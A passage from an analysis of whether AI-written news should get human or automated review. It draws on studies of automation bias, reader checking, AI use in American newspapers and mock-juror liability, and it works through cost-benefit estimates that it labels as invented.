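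Payment seemed to work better in *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning questions with a chatbot available. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants in one experiment who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. In another experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents for a right answer and learned at once whether they were right. People rejected 42% of wrong advice with this payment and feedback, compared with 20% without them, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

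That experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Liability is a poor substitute for either, because a reviewer who approves a libel may hear about it two years later, if at all, and the operator pays the damages. A company could copy the experiment more closely by adding articles with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and telling them immediately which ones they missed.

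Even trained professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than a useful product would have.

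In a newer study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion exceeded 25%. In 29, good advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure did not make the experts give way to wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% isn't comparable with the mammogram results because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right.

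The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why results vary. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, and four didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for newspapers that use their own editors, but not for operators that would hire the cheapest people available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

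*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently. This matters for news, where reviewers can easily check a draft against court records or health leaflets if the software shows them beside it. If reviewers have to search for the source, review will probably catch fewer errors and cost more.

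None of these experiments involved editors checking news articles for libel. A rate between 30% and 80% seems plausible for accusations, depending on whether the reviewer sees the sources. At 30%, the news site's targeted review would prevent €438,000 of harm, which is still more than its cost. The conclusions that review is worth doing for society but doesn't pay for the operator therefore don't depend much on the guess of 60%.

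### Leaving the checking to readers

An operator may prefer to add a warning and let readers check. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time. People often overstate how much they check, and these respondents were describing AI tools, whose output they know to be AI-written.

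Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnoses. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations could increase it, because they made an answer seem complete without making it easier to check.

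Leaving the checking to readers also wastes time. If 1,000 people each spent one minute checking the article about the teacher, they would use almost 17 hours to do what a reviewer could do in ten minutes. Most couldn't check it, because they don't have the court record. A parent reading about a child's medicine can check the label on the bottle, but the operator can correct the mistake once for everybody.

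### Software that checks software

An automated check may appeal to an operator more than a human reviewer does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a second model checks each of the 73,000 accusations against its sources, at two cents each, and catches 40% of the harmful ones. This costs €1,460 a year and prevents €584,000 of harm. Even if only 5% of victims recover damages, the check saves the operator €29,200 under strict liability. Weak liability can therefore make automated checks worthwhile even when human review would cost the operator far more than it saves.

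Whether reviewers are still worth paying for then depends on which mistakes the software misses. If reviewers catch 60% of the remaining harmful articles, they prevent about €526,000 of harm at a cost of €292,000. If the software has already caught the easy ones and reviewers catch only 30% of the rest, they prevent about €263,000 of harm, which is less than they cost.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. This risk is real if the same model writes and checks the article. It is smaller if the checker is a simple program that compares dates of birth, which doesn't share a language model's blind spots. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how often automated checkers miss the same mistakes as the models they check.

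Courts could encourage these checks under ordinary negligence law. An operator that spent two cents on an article when €4 of human review was justified would still be careless. But a judge may be more willing to blame an operator for skipping a check that costs almost nothing than for not hiring four or five reviewers.

### AI text in newspapers that already face liability

Newspapers are liable for their own articles, so their behaviour offers some indirect evidence. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classed 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

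The researchers then read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing it, two prohibited it, and the researchers found no public policy for the other 186.

They also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quote or wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. These newspapers can't blame a third party for their own text, yet liability evidently had not led them to catch such mistakes. This is only limited evidence that liability fails to encourage review, because most invented claims defame and injure nobody, so no one has a legal reason to sue over them.

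The subjects of the articles fit the theory better. Pangram's average AI score was 27.7% for weather, 11.7% for health, and 5.2% for crime, law and justice. Editors may be keeping AI away from the stories most likely to bring a lawsuit. They may also be using it for routine work such as weather reports, and errors in health stories can injure people too. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and a detector can't tell whether an editor checked an article after the AI wrote it.

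The closest experiment on liability itself, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), had 199 mock jurors each judge two cases of harm involving generative AI. They decided whether the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system itself were each at fault, and some divided the blame under different rules on shared liability. One rule makes a defendant liable for the whole loss once its share of the fault passes a threshold. Such a study can help an operator predict what a jury would make it pay, but it doesn't test whether the operator would hire a reviewer as a result.

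New York could provide a better test, because private people there must prove actual malice when a story concerns a matter of public interest, which most other states don't require. Researchers could check a sample of AI-written crime stories against court records for newspaper chains that publish in New York and neighbouring states, then compare the error rates. If liability encourages review, the New York papers should make more mistakes about private people. The comparison would work best for papers that set their own rules, because a chain that uses one system for all its papers would blur the difference.
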